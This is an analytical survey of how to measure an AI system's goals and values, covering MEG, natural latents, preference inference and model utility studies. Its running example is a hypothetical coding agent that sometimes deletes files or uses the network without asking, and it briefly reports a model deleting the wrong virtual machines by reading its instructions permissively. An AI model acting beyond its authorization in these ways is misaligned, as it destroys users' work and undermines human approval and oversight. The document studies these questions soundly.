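MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the system supposedly wants it. For every average utility that the system could achieve, we take the most random way of behaving that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the system except how well it does. From these we pick whichever best predicts what the system actually does, and compare its predictions with those of someone who thinks every option is equally likely:

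MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here, π is the system's actual policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. D is a decision, Pa_D is whatever directly influences that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The maximum is over the most random policies, π*.

Their main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If we assume it wants cheese, the best we can do is predict that it will go towards the cheese with 80% probability, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69. These scores use natural logarithms. In bits they are 0.28 and 1, which is how much we save per decision by knowing what the mouse wants.

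MEG measures this saving without subtracting the bits needed to state the utility function, so it includes only the second term of the two-part code. Suppose our coding agent's goal concerns whether the user gets to approve an action beforehand. A utility function that values approval equally for files and for the network scores 0.673 bits per decision. One that values it more for files can match both rates and scores 0.695. The finer goal scores higher whether we observe 100 decisions or a million. When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score in a class of functions, so adding more detailed functions to the class can never lower the result.

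One of their experiments shows the same tendency. An agent had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff to reach a goal area, which the researchers enlarged from one square to four. As the area grew, the agent's score for its true goal fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the area and so looked as if it wanted only those squares. MEG therefore gave a higher score to a narrower goal than to the one the agent had been optimizing.

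They also prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, MEG is at least as high for the nearer outcome. For example, if an agent's asking about deletions affects a user's satisfaction only through which files survive, MEG will be at least as high for the files as for the user's satisfaction. This also favors specific, immediate goals over broad ones.

MacDermott and colleagues are aware that a sufficiently detailed utility function can fit anything. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. They avoid this by defining goals over outcomes that exclude the system's actions, and mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative. The penalty would bring back the missing term, along with its dependence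 on n. They also accept that the score can change if we record an outcome as yes or no instead of in finer steps, and recommend treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that a given set of variables provides.

### Interpretations that cost nothing

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that if we require only that a system's behaviour be consistent with some goal, every system has at least one interpretation that fits, although it may be trivial, and most have many. An interpretation consists of a goal and an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, which need not be the real one. It fits if the system's behaviour maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once.

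A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a system behaves deterministically if and only if its behaviour is the single best choice for some combination of goal and environment. One such combination always exists for a deterministic system, in which it believes that doing anything else would end all chance of success. By this standard, a coding agent that wipes a folder could simply want to type the command that wipes it.

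This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify agents by checking whether they are optimal for something, and McGregor and colleagues present it as a challenge to Orseau's approach. Description length seems to provide a good answer. A goal that lists everything the system does takes about as many bits to state as the behaviour itself, while "It wants to win at Go" takes far fewer. McGregor and colleagues say their framework cannot rank interpretations by how natural or useful they are, and suspect that considering the limits on a system's reasoning may lead to a solution.

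Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add a requirement about what happens inside the system. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of its environment.) Each internal state must correspond to a belief, the beliefs must update by Bayes' rule, and the actions must be optimal given those beliefs. Several internal states can correspond to the same belief, so an interpretation can leave out physical detail. But the requirement is only that the interpretation be consistent, so it gives no reason to prefer one that leaves out more detail over one that leaves out less, or the reverse.

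### Goals that differ by one detail

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind can be objective, partly because the same behavior can fit both broader and more specific goals. They ask whether a mouse running to cheese in a grid wants that piece or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or just have it for later, and whether it would still run if the cheese were in another grid. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal defined by the conditions p₁ to pₙ from one with the further condition pₙ₊₁. They think this is very difficult without precise definitions of the goals, which would be impractical to write outside toy examples.

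The two-part code can handle such cases. Suppose we want to know whether an agent asks before deleting files or does so only on weekdays. If it has only worked on weekdays, both descriptions predict the record equally well and the first is shorter. If the agent then deletes a file on a Saturday without asking, recording this takes 5.6 bits under a rule that gave it a 98% chance of asking, but only 0.03 bits under a rule that gave it a 98% chance of not asking at weekends. If the extra condition took five bits to state, that one deletion would be enough to make the second description shorter overall.

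So we can distinguish goals that differ in grain whenever the agent meets a situation where they lead to different actions. Experimenters can also create such situations, by replacing the cheese or moving it to another grid. This answers much of the objection. But if the record contains no such situation, we default to the shorter description and have learned nothing about what the agent would do at weekends. Also, the code can compare only the conditions somebody thought to include. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that looks for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. We would never discover this by comparing "this cheese" with "any cheese".

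They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, but does not reveal a property of the system itself. This seems too strong as an argument against compression, because the number of bits a given description saves on a given record is an objective fact. They allow that such measures could be useful heuristics if researchers are open about their assumptions. But they are right that somebody has to supply the list of descriptions, and that the list affects the answer.

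### Values or mistakes?

Another difficulty is that an agent's behaviour depends on both its values and how well it pursues them. If the coding agent fails to ask before 2% of deletions, it may care about asking but sometimes slip, or it may not care very much. When GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, OpenAI attributed this both to eagerness to finish the task, which is something like a value, and to reading its instructions too permissively, which is something like an error.

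In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that simplicity can't separate what an agent wants from how it acts on those wants. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a strange enough planner.

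We might expect the strange pairs to be complicated, so that a preference for short descriptions would rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of them are among the simplest. For our coding agent, they would be as follows:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever it wants.
- The agent wants to take exactly the actions it takes, and always does what it wants most at that moment.
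- The agent wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does what it wants least.

The proof shows that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a short program can compute the policy from the pair by running the planner on the reward function. Each of the pairs above consists of the policy and a few lines of code, so each is close to the minimum complexity. More sensible pairs are probably more complex. A sensible pair for humans, for instance, has to specify how far irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs have this extra complexity and give several reasons to expect it, but they don't prove it.

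Even if we could exclude all the degenerate pairs, any pair (p, R) that is compatible with a policy would still have an opposite, (−p, −R), that is also compatible with it. In the opposite pair, the agent wants the reverse, but its planner works against what it wants. Reversing both parts takes only a few bits, so an agent that competently seeks the user's approval and one that incompetently tries to avoid it have descriptions of almost the same length. MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG has the same feature, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high for wanting cheese as one that always runs towards it. They suggest adding a minus sign to the score of any system that does worse than chance.

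More observation won't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about their result, compares this with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability, but it doesn't matter which one we use. For preferences it matters a great deal, because someone trying to give the agent what it wants would do opposite things depending on which pair they accepted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that acting on the wrong reward function could lead to a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

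How far this undermines compression depends on what we mean by a value. If a value is a lasting disposition, then asking before 98% of deletions is part of the agent's policy. Every compatible pair produces the same policy, so the choice between one rate and two is unaffected. The result does affect claims that go beyond the policy, such as "it wants the user to stay in control". Whether such a claim is true matters if the agent changes. If a developer improved the agent's planning and left its reward function alone, an agent that had been seeking approval would ask more reliably, whereas one that had been trying and failing to avoid approval would learn to stop asking.

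Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People regularly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and often agree. People must therefore share what the paper calls normative assumptions, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Orseau and colleagues make such an assumption when they suppose that an agent takes a best action apart from random errors. This is reasonable, but the researchers supplied the assumption rather than deriving it from the code.

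### Which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could design a programming language in which the account they favour of an agent is the single digit 0 and all the others are extremely long. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the number of bits needed to describe one language in the other, but that constant can be as large as we like. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

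Small differences between languages can change the result of the worked example. In the original calculation, the fine description overtook the coarse one at 166 decisions. If we state each rate only as precisely as its own half of the decisions allows, the extra rate takes one bit less and the fine description overtakes at about 107. If we instead keep the original precision but also have to say which of eight ways of sorting the decisions we are using, as in the sixteen-moment log, splitting takes three bits more and the fine description overtakes at about 320. None of these languages is unreasonable, but for a record of 200 decisions the first two favor the fine description and the third favors the coarse one.

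*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agency in general, arguing that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a reference frame.

The usual reply is that the choice of language matters less as the record gets longer, because it adds at most a fixed number of bits however much the agent does. Orseau and colleagues rely on this when they say that the initial bias quickly vanishes with evidence. At 1,000 decisions, the fine description of the coding agent is 17 bits shorter, and it is the shorter description under all three of the codes above. A language would reverse this result only if it needed about 17 more bits to express the difference between files and the network, which is enough bits to pick one distinction out of roughly 130,000.

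This also guards against a critic who searches through many descriptions until one shows a difference. If the critic could choose from 3,307 distinctions, the number of entries in *Values in the Wild*, naming one would take about 12 bits. The fine description would then need about 740 decisions to become shorter, instead of 166. A distinction found by chance would usually save fewer bits than the 12 needed to name it.

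However, this reply conflicts with the earlier result about record length, because a longer record makes the choice of language matter less but also makes the best description finer. A record long enough to settle any argument about language might also be long enough to justify separate rates for documents and temporary files. Compression can give a clear answer only if some records are long enough that one description leads by more bits than any plausible change of language could make up, but short enough that smaller differences are not yet worth stating.

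Within that range, the developer and the critic could agree on a language and a record length before testing the agent, and then accept the shortest description. They would still need a reason to choose one vocabulary over another, such as evidence that people and machines with different starting points tend to arrive at the same distinctions.

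## Are values natural abstractions?

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis would give the developer and the critic a reason of this kind. The hypothesis is that short summaries of the world can leave out nearly all the detail and still predict well, that humans use these summaries, and that a wide range of other minds, including AI systems, come to use the same ones.

His standard example is a tree. *Alignment By Default*, his 2020 forum post, explains that anyone who thinks of a heap of molecules as a tree ignores the position of each molecule and the pattern of the bark. They lose little by this, because noise wipes out most of that detail before it can affect anything far away. A bird looking for a perch and a drone trying not to crash both need to know roughly where the tree is and how tall it is, but not what its molecules are doing. Any mind with limited memory has a reason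 to keep that kind of information and drop the molecular detail.

Some of the three claims could be true and others false, since the world might permit many good summaries, and humans and machines might use different ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, argue that people, at least, must share most of their summaries, because babies learn a new word from a handful of examples and so must already have narrowed down what it could mean. They also cite evidence that neural networks contain recognizable human concepts and have partly similar internals. They conclude that convergence is common in practice, and look for conditions that would guarantee it.

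### When two minds must share a concept

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and make exactly the same predictions about them. They may still explain those predictions differently. Each model contains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity posited to explain how the observed ones are related, and Alice's need not resemble Bob's. Armstrong and Mindermann raised the same problem for preferences with their pairs of planners and rewards. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

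The answer involves two conditions on a latent variable Λ. The first is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, if we roll a die of unknown bias many times, the early rolls help us predict the later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias could predict the later rolls just as well without seeing the early ones.

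The other condition is redundancy, which means that we can read Λ off either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant in this sense across small patches of it, because we can work out the colour from any one patch.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Temperature is redundant because measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost exactly the same value. It also mediates between chunks that are well apart, because collisions between molecules scramble all other information, so the chunks have nothing more in common once we know the temperature.

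Their central theorem is that whatever mediates between two things determines everything that is redundant between them. Suppose that Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, so that once we know Λ, learning X₁ gives us no new information about X₂. Suppose also that we can work out another quantity, Λ′, from either X₁ or X₂ alone. If we learn X₁, we can work out Λ′, which is also a fact about X₂. Since this can't be new information once we know Λ, Λ must already determine Λ′.

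If Alice's latent variable is natural, she is guaranteed that Bob's determines it, because natural latent variables are redundant and Bob's mediates by assumption.

No other kind of latent variable has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once we know X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's latent variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. *minimal motivation of natural latents* extends the argument to more than two parts. Bob could then use all the parts except one, so Alice must be able to recover her latent variable whichever part is missing.

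The theorem also holds approximately. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ′ that remain after we see one part. The mediation error, ε_med, measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from independent given Λ. Once we know Λ, at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′ remain.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin. Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then repeats the process. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches will almost always have the same median unless the bias is very close to one half. If Carol starts out thinking every bias is equally likely, seeing one batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. The theorem then implies that someone who knew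 the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

Neither quantity in this example is an exact natural latent. The median doesn't mediate, since coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time have the same median but produce very different batches. The bias isn't exactly redundant, since no finite batch reveals it with certainty. Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if we can read some fact from both parts with certainty and the parts are independent once we know it.

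Part of the wider theory has needed correction. Wentworth and Lorell had previously used a looser, "stochastic" definition, under which seeing one part need not reveal the latent variable, as long as also seeing the other part would add no information about it. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, offered a proof that whenever a looser natural latent exists, a strict one exists too, with a comparable error. The forum version of *Natural Latents* cited this proof to show that the strict definition lost no generality, but an update now says the proof was fatally flawed. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026) reports counterexamples in which one step of the proof has unlimited error, along with evidence that the conclusion is true anyway. A note on the original post announces a new proof,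 a year after the first. The two theorems about Alice and Bob use the strict definition, so their validity does not depend on this result, but the range of cases they cover does.

### Whose values?

People who ask whether values are natural abstractions may mean the things humans value, human values themselves, or an AI system's values.

Wentworth thinks that the things humans value are natural abstractions. We care about high-level things like friends, music and forests rather than arrangements of quantum fields. If he is right, an AI that models the world well will probably have concepts for most of what we value.

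Wentworth is less sure about human values themselves. *Alignment By Default* argued that "human" is a natural abstraction, just as "tree" is, and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He has since said that the post failed to distinguish human values from the things humans value, and that he is agnostic about whether human values are a natural abstraction. He thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates, though perhaps only in an environment made up mostly of human minds.

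Human values seem more like the shape of the human body than like a sphere. Most civilizations would probably come up with the concept of a sphere, but they would have no concept of the human body's shape until they dealt with humans, and then they would soon need one. Similarly, representing human values is useful for a system trained on human writing, even if those values are an accident of our evolution.

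Whether an AI's own values are natural abstractions is a separate question, and the one that matters to the developer and the critic. An agent could understand authorization very well and still do things it isn't authorized to do. *Alignment By Default* also distinguishes knowing human values from being motivated by them. Even if a system had a simple representation of human values, Wentworth gave only a 10–20% chance that further training would lead it to pursue them, which made the whole path about 10% likely.

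An AI's values are natural abstractions only if different observers who study the system arrive at the same description of its dispositions, as anyone who deals with humans arrives at a concept of their shape. Here the AI is part of the world that the observers are trying to predict. Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their theorem to this case, but we can by treating stretches of the AI's behaviour as X₁ and X₂.

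### Two batches of decisions

The coding agent asks for permission 94% of the time. If its habits stay the same across two batches of 1,000 decisions, and each decision is independent of the others given those habits, then an observer who doesn't know the habits can learn about the second batch from the first.

If we ignore for now the difference between files and the network, the exact rate mediates between the batches, just as the bias of Carol's coin does. But it is not redundant, because the rate in a batch of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, so two observers who each saw one batch would typically disagree by about a percentage point. The exact rate does not quite qualify even under the looser definition, because a second batch of equal size adds about half a bit of information about it, however large the batches are.

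We can make the rate more redundant by rounding it, but then it mediates less well. If we know only that the rate is 95% to the nearest five points, it could be anywhere from 92.5% to 97.5%, and an observer who sees 93% in one batch should expect a rate near 93% in the other. The table shows the trade-off, assuming that all rates in the range are equally likely and that the standard error is always 0.75 points.

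| Rate rounded to the nearest | Chance that one batch gives the right rounded rate | Bits that one batch still reveals about the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 47% | 0.01 |
| 5 points | 88% | 0.7 |
| 10 points | 94% | 1.4 |

No row is clearly the best, and the figures depend on batch size. With 100,000 decisions per batch, the standard error falls to about 0.075 points, and rounding to the nearest point gives the same results as rounding to the nearest ten points did with the smaller batches. Observers with more data can therefore share a more precise concept of the agent's habits, much as a longer record justified a longer description under the two-part code.

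The same applies to the choice between one rate and two. Suppose each batch contains 500 decisions about files and 500 about the network, with the same rates as in the earlier example (98% and 90%). The overall rate no longer mediates, because an agent that asks less about the network in one batch will also do so in the other. The pair of rates does mediate, and the eight-point gap between them is clear in each batch, because its standard error is only about 1.5 points. In batches of 50 decisions in total, the standard error is 6.6 points, so a single batch would hardly show the gap, and observers with that little data could share only the coarse description.

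Even with large batches, the theorem allows different descriptions of the same information. Two natural latents over the same parts always determine each other, but they can take different forms. One observer might say that the agent asks 98% of the time about files and 90% about the network, while another might say that it averages 94% across the two and asks eight points more often about files. Each observer could work out the other's figures, so both descriptions are equally natural. The developer could still headline the average, and the critic the gap.

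### Dividing behaviour by date or by topic

How we divide the agent's behaviour matters even more than how much of it we have. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about dice. Their bound on the error grows with the number of parts, so it is poor if we treat 1,000 rolls as 1,000 separate parts and much better if we treat the first 500 and the last 500 as two parts.

How we divide the coding agent's log can change which concept is natural. Suppose that each version of the agent either always or never asks before deleting files, and either always or never asks before using the network. Suppose also that training sets each habit independently, with even odds. If we divide the log by date, each half reveals both habits, so the natural latent is the pair of them, a fine-grained description containing two bits of information. If we divide the same log by topic, with deletions in one part and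 network use in the other, the two parts share no information, so the natural latent is empty.

Suppose instead that a single lesson in training sets both habits, so that the agent either always asks or never does. Dividing by date or by topic then gives the same natural latent, one bit for whether the agent asks. "Stays within its authorization" would describe the agent well, and observers who had seen only deletions could agree about it with observers who had seen only network use.

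Real agents are probably somewhere in between. If the two habits match in 90% of versions, knowing one gives about 0.53 bits of information about the other, but no single fact can be read with certainty from each topic on its own. An empty latent leaves the 0.53 bits unexplained. Using the deletion habit as the latent explains them, but an observer who has seen only network use still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that habit. When traits are linked this loosely, there is no good natural latent between the topics, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that two observers will share a concept for what the topics have in common.

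The definition of a value gives some guidance on which division to use. A value is a lasting disposition, so it should at least show up in batches from different dates. Anyone who describes an agent with a broad term such as "stays within its authorization" is also claiming that it behaves similarly across topics, and should show that the trait is redundant across them. This is a reasonable test of whether a broad description is justified, but it doesn't make narrower habits any less real.

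### Several grains at once

A natural latent has to be readable from every part, but some patterns in behaviour affect only some parts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows for this by using many latent variables, each assigned to the set of parts it helps explain. This is a bit like organizing a notebook so that someone with a question about certain parts should be able to look up the relevant entries without reading much else.

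Eisenstat scores an arrangement by how many bits someone would have to read to reconstruct any given selection of the parts. That number can never be less than the information in those parts, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every selection. With only two parts, the variable they share in a perfect condensation is an exact natural latent. Eisenstat's main result, which is also similar to Wentworth and Lorell's, is that if two people each condense the same parts well enough, their latent variables must approximately correspond.

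For the coding agent, we might take four logs, one for deletions and one for network use in each of January and February. A good condensation would assign all four logs a general tendency to ask, the two deletion logs a habit specific to deletion, and each log its own accidents from that month. It can therefore include both "stays within its authorization" and "asks before deleting files". The discussion of *You can simply define redunds over collections of subsets* raises the same possibility for natural latents, since a single set of variables may produce several at different levels of organization.

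This seems closer to the truth about values than any theory that picks a single level of description. It could also settle part of the dispute between the developer and the critic, because they could agree on a hierarchy of dispositions and the contexts each one covers. They would first have to agree on the four logs, and they would still have to decide which level to use when asking whether the agent's values have drifted.

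### Do different observers form the same concepts?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share abstractions mostly because the minds are similar, not because the world favours those abstractions. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and a tarantula will never have a good concept of Bulgaria, no matter how much information about the country it is exposed to.

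An instructive example is a game on a grid of six by six pixels, each black or white, with two players who differ only in their goals. Both see the same grid, can flip the same pixels and have the same limit on the length of their programs. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. The first player will probably develop the concepts of top and bottom, and the second the concepts of rim and middle.

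In his reply in the discussion of the post, Wentworth agrees that minds must deal with mostly the same environment, but not that they need the same senses. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once their capabilities had grown. He also says that it would count against the hypothesis if minds with different goals and constraints failed to converge, provided that their situation called for general-purpose capabilities and they had acquired them. Less capable minds may use only some of the natural abstractions, but he expects them to draw on the same discrete set. A mind could in principle do without natural abstractions, but it might need exponentially more computation or data.

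This makes the hypothesis testable, although a defender could always explain away a failure by saying that one of the minds was not general enough. The pixel game is a weak counterexample by this standard, because neither player needs to be able to do anything else. And if both played on the same grid, each would have to predict the other, so the first player would have a reason to learn about the rim.

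The developer and the critic are like players who share a grid. They want different things but have to predict the same agent. With enough experience of the agent, each has reason to learn any distinction that helps predict it, including those the other cares about. They would probably end up with a shared vocabulary of both coarse and fine terms, which would let them understand each other's claims but wouldn't determine which one to act on.

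Wentworth's reply also relies on natural abstractions forming a discrete set, which the theorems do not show. Any small patch of a spinning gear is enough to determine the gear's speed and temperature, and therefore also speed times temperature, speed squared times temperature, and endless other combinations. All these quantities are redundant, but people use only speed and temperature as concepts. The average and the gap in the coding agent's rates raise the same problem. Something else must explain why we prefer some ways of dividing up the information to others, perhaps that speed and temperature have separate causes and change separately.

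### What the theorems take for granted

So far, Alice and Bob have made exactly the same predictions, but real observers agree only roughly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* identifies this as a potential weakness. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ each consist of a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that X₂ is a copy of X₁, while Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated, but each allows a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that the other is right. Their predictions differ by at most about 50 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. That is tiny compared with the two million bits they are predicting, yet Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

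Alice and Bob could settle their disagreement by looking at one pair of strings, so the example is not very troubling when observers have plenty of data. It is more troubling for situations nobody has observed yet. A developer and a critic who have seen the same logs might still disagree about how the agent would behave with powers it has never had. The theorem would then not guarantee that they share a concept of the agent's caution.

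Alice and Bob also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Suppose we know that two particles are either both to the left of a point or both to the right of it. We can work out which side they are on from the position of either one, so this information is redundant. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and in those terms the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth answers that physics gives us a preferred way to divide the world, because things mostly affect what is close to them in space and time. It would be perverse to use a variable that combined five distant places, and how we describe each place on its own doesn't affect the redundancy.

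This answer works well for a gas. It is less helpful for an agent's behaviour, because grouping actions by nearness in time gives very different results from grouping them by similarity of topic. Two deletions a month apart may have more in common than a deletion and a network request a second apart.

Critics also complained that some of Wentworth's earlier theorems applied only to infinitely many variables or in the limit of infinite distance. The world contains only finitely many windows, so a theorem of that kind can't explain why we have the concept of a window. The 2025 theorem largely answers this complaint, because it works for two variables and bounds the error. It doesn't answer the related complaint that the theory assumes what most needs explaining, which is why the world so often contains small, easily computed summaries. So when studying an agent's values, we would have to find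 out by observation whether a trait was redundant.

Another gap is that the theorems cover information but not computation. If Bob's latent variable is an encrypted copy of Alice's, his determines hers and the guarantee holds. But without the key, he might need longer than the age of the universe to work hers out. This matters a good deal for the hope that an AI will represent human values in a form we can find and use, since a representation could contain all the right information and still be unreadable. It matters less for the developer and the critic, who can explain their terms to each other.

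There might also be too many natural abstractions. Temperature meets the conditions almost perfectly, but windows don't, and honesty and caution wouldn't either. If we relax the conditions enough to include them, we may include many other concepts too, and which of these a mind used would then depend on its design, training and goals. The coding agent gives some support to this worry, because several ways of rounding its rate came close to meeting both conditions and none stood out.

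### Alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, expects AI systems to think in concepts very unlike ours. But a commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that he has also partly endorsed the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to resemble ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, so he would not be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons. He expects them to differ more when they concern possible actions, and most of all when they concern the AI's own workings.

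If he is right, values are among the worst candidates for natural abstractions, because they concern how to act and, in the case of an AI's own values, the AI itself. The best evidence for the hypothesis concerns things like trees and temperature, and may not carry over to values. Wentworth's doubts about human values are consistent with this, although he is more optimistic about concepts in general.

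The dispute has a narrower bearing on descriptions of an AI's values, because the people describing them are outside the system. They can treat its behaviour as part of the world to predict, like the behaviour of a gas or a tree, and converge on a description even if the AI lacks the concepts they use. But they should then be careful when asking the AI about its values. If it has no concept that matches "stays within its authorization", or has one with different boundaries, even a sincere answer about whether it does so may not mean what they think.

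## At what level are language models' choices predictable?

We invented the coding agent's rates in the last two sections, and which grain was best depended on the numbers we chose. To learn about real systems, we would fit a coarse description and a fine one to part of a system's behaviour and see which better predicts the rest. Psychologists have run this kind of test on people, but researchers who study language models have asked narrower questions: how well a description at one grain predicts behaviour, how much answers change with the wording of a question, and how much of a model's error is random.

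### Broad and narrow traits in people

Personality psychologists often summarize a person by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each covers several narrower traits, called facets. Facets in turn cover nuances, which are so narrow that a single questionnaire item can measure one. A conscientiousness score, for example, averages the answers to separate questions about preparing in advance and leaving belongings lying around.

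In the 1950s, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described the trade-off between broad and narrow measures with two terms from communication engineering, bandwidth and fidelity. With a limited number of questions, a test can measure many things roughly or a few things precisely.

Anne Seeboth and René Mõttus, in *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions* (2018), studied 40 life outcomes among 8,719 British adults who had answered 50 questions about their personality. One set of statistical models predicted the outcomes from Big Five scores, and another used the 50 separate answers. They fitted both sets of models on part of the sample and tested them on the rest. The models using separate answers explained about 30% more of the variation on average, whether the outcome was broad or specific.

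This result is convincing because it was tested on people left out of the fit, since fifty numbers will nearly always fit old data better than five. The gain is modest in absolute terms, because personality explains only a small part of most life outcomes. If the Big Five explained 5% of the variation in some outcome, 30% more would be 6.5%. The result also depends on having thousands of people. With a few dozen, the estimates for fifty separate items would be mostly noise, and the broad traits would probably predict better, as the coarse description of the coding agent did when the record was short.

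Another line of research divides behaviour by situation. Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that broad traits are poor predictors of what someone will do in a particular situation, with correlations that seldom exceed about 0.3. He, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright later recorded how each child at a summer camp behaved in five kinds of situation, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Of two children with similar overall levels of aggression, one might be aggressive mainly towards peers who teased him and the other mainly towards adults who warned him. Each child's pattern across situations was fairly stable over the summer, and in 1995 Mischel and Shoda published a theory that treats such patterns as part of personality, not as noise around an average.

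The coding agent that asks 98% of the time about files and 90% of the time about the network shows this kind of if-then pattern. If language models resemble people, finer descriptions should predict their choices better when there is enough data. But the human studies don't identify a best level of detail either. Single questionnaire items predicted best partly because nobody in that comparison tested anything finer.

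### A number for every outcome

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt so far to predict language models' choices from their values. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs by answering "A" or "B". They gave each model each selected pair 20 times, ten in each order, to estimate the probability that it preferred one outcome to the other.

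They then fitted a utility function. Each outcome o has a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(o) with variance σ²(o), and the model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% if two averages are equal and 84% if they are one combined standard deviation apart.

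By default, the method fits utilities to about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, and the important test is on pairs left out of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues report in the conference version of the paper that GPT-4o's fitted utilities picked the preferred outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to a chooser that answered at random. Accuracy was higher for more capable models, with a correlation of about 0.76 between accuracy and score on MMLU, a broad exam. More capable models' preferences also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%.

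This is a strong real pattern by Dennett's standard. Recording GPT-4o's preferred outcome in every pair verbatim would take 124,750 bits, while a ranking of the 500 outcomes takes about 3,800. If the ranking predicted 92% of the choices correctly, recording the exceptions would take about another 50,000 bits, and the total would still be less than half the length of the verbatim record.

But the study tested only one level of description, a separate number for each outcome. The result shows that this description is better than none, but not that we need 500 numbers. Perhaps ten would do nearly as well, if they measured how much the model cares about things like money, human welfare and its own survival, and we could calculate the utility of each outcome from them. Or 500 might be too few, if the model's preferences depend on the situation in which it chooses.

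The paper also reports results on lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. We could therefore describe such a model more coarsely, without listing a separate utility for every lottery.

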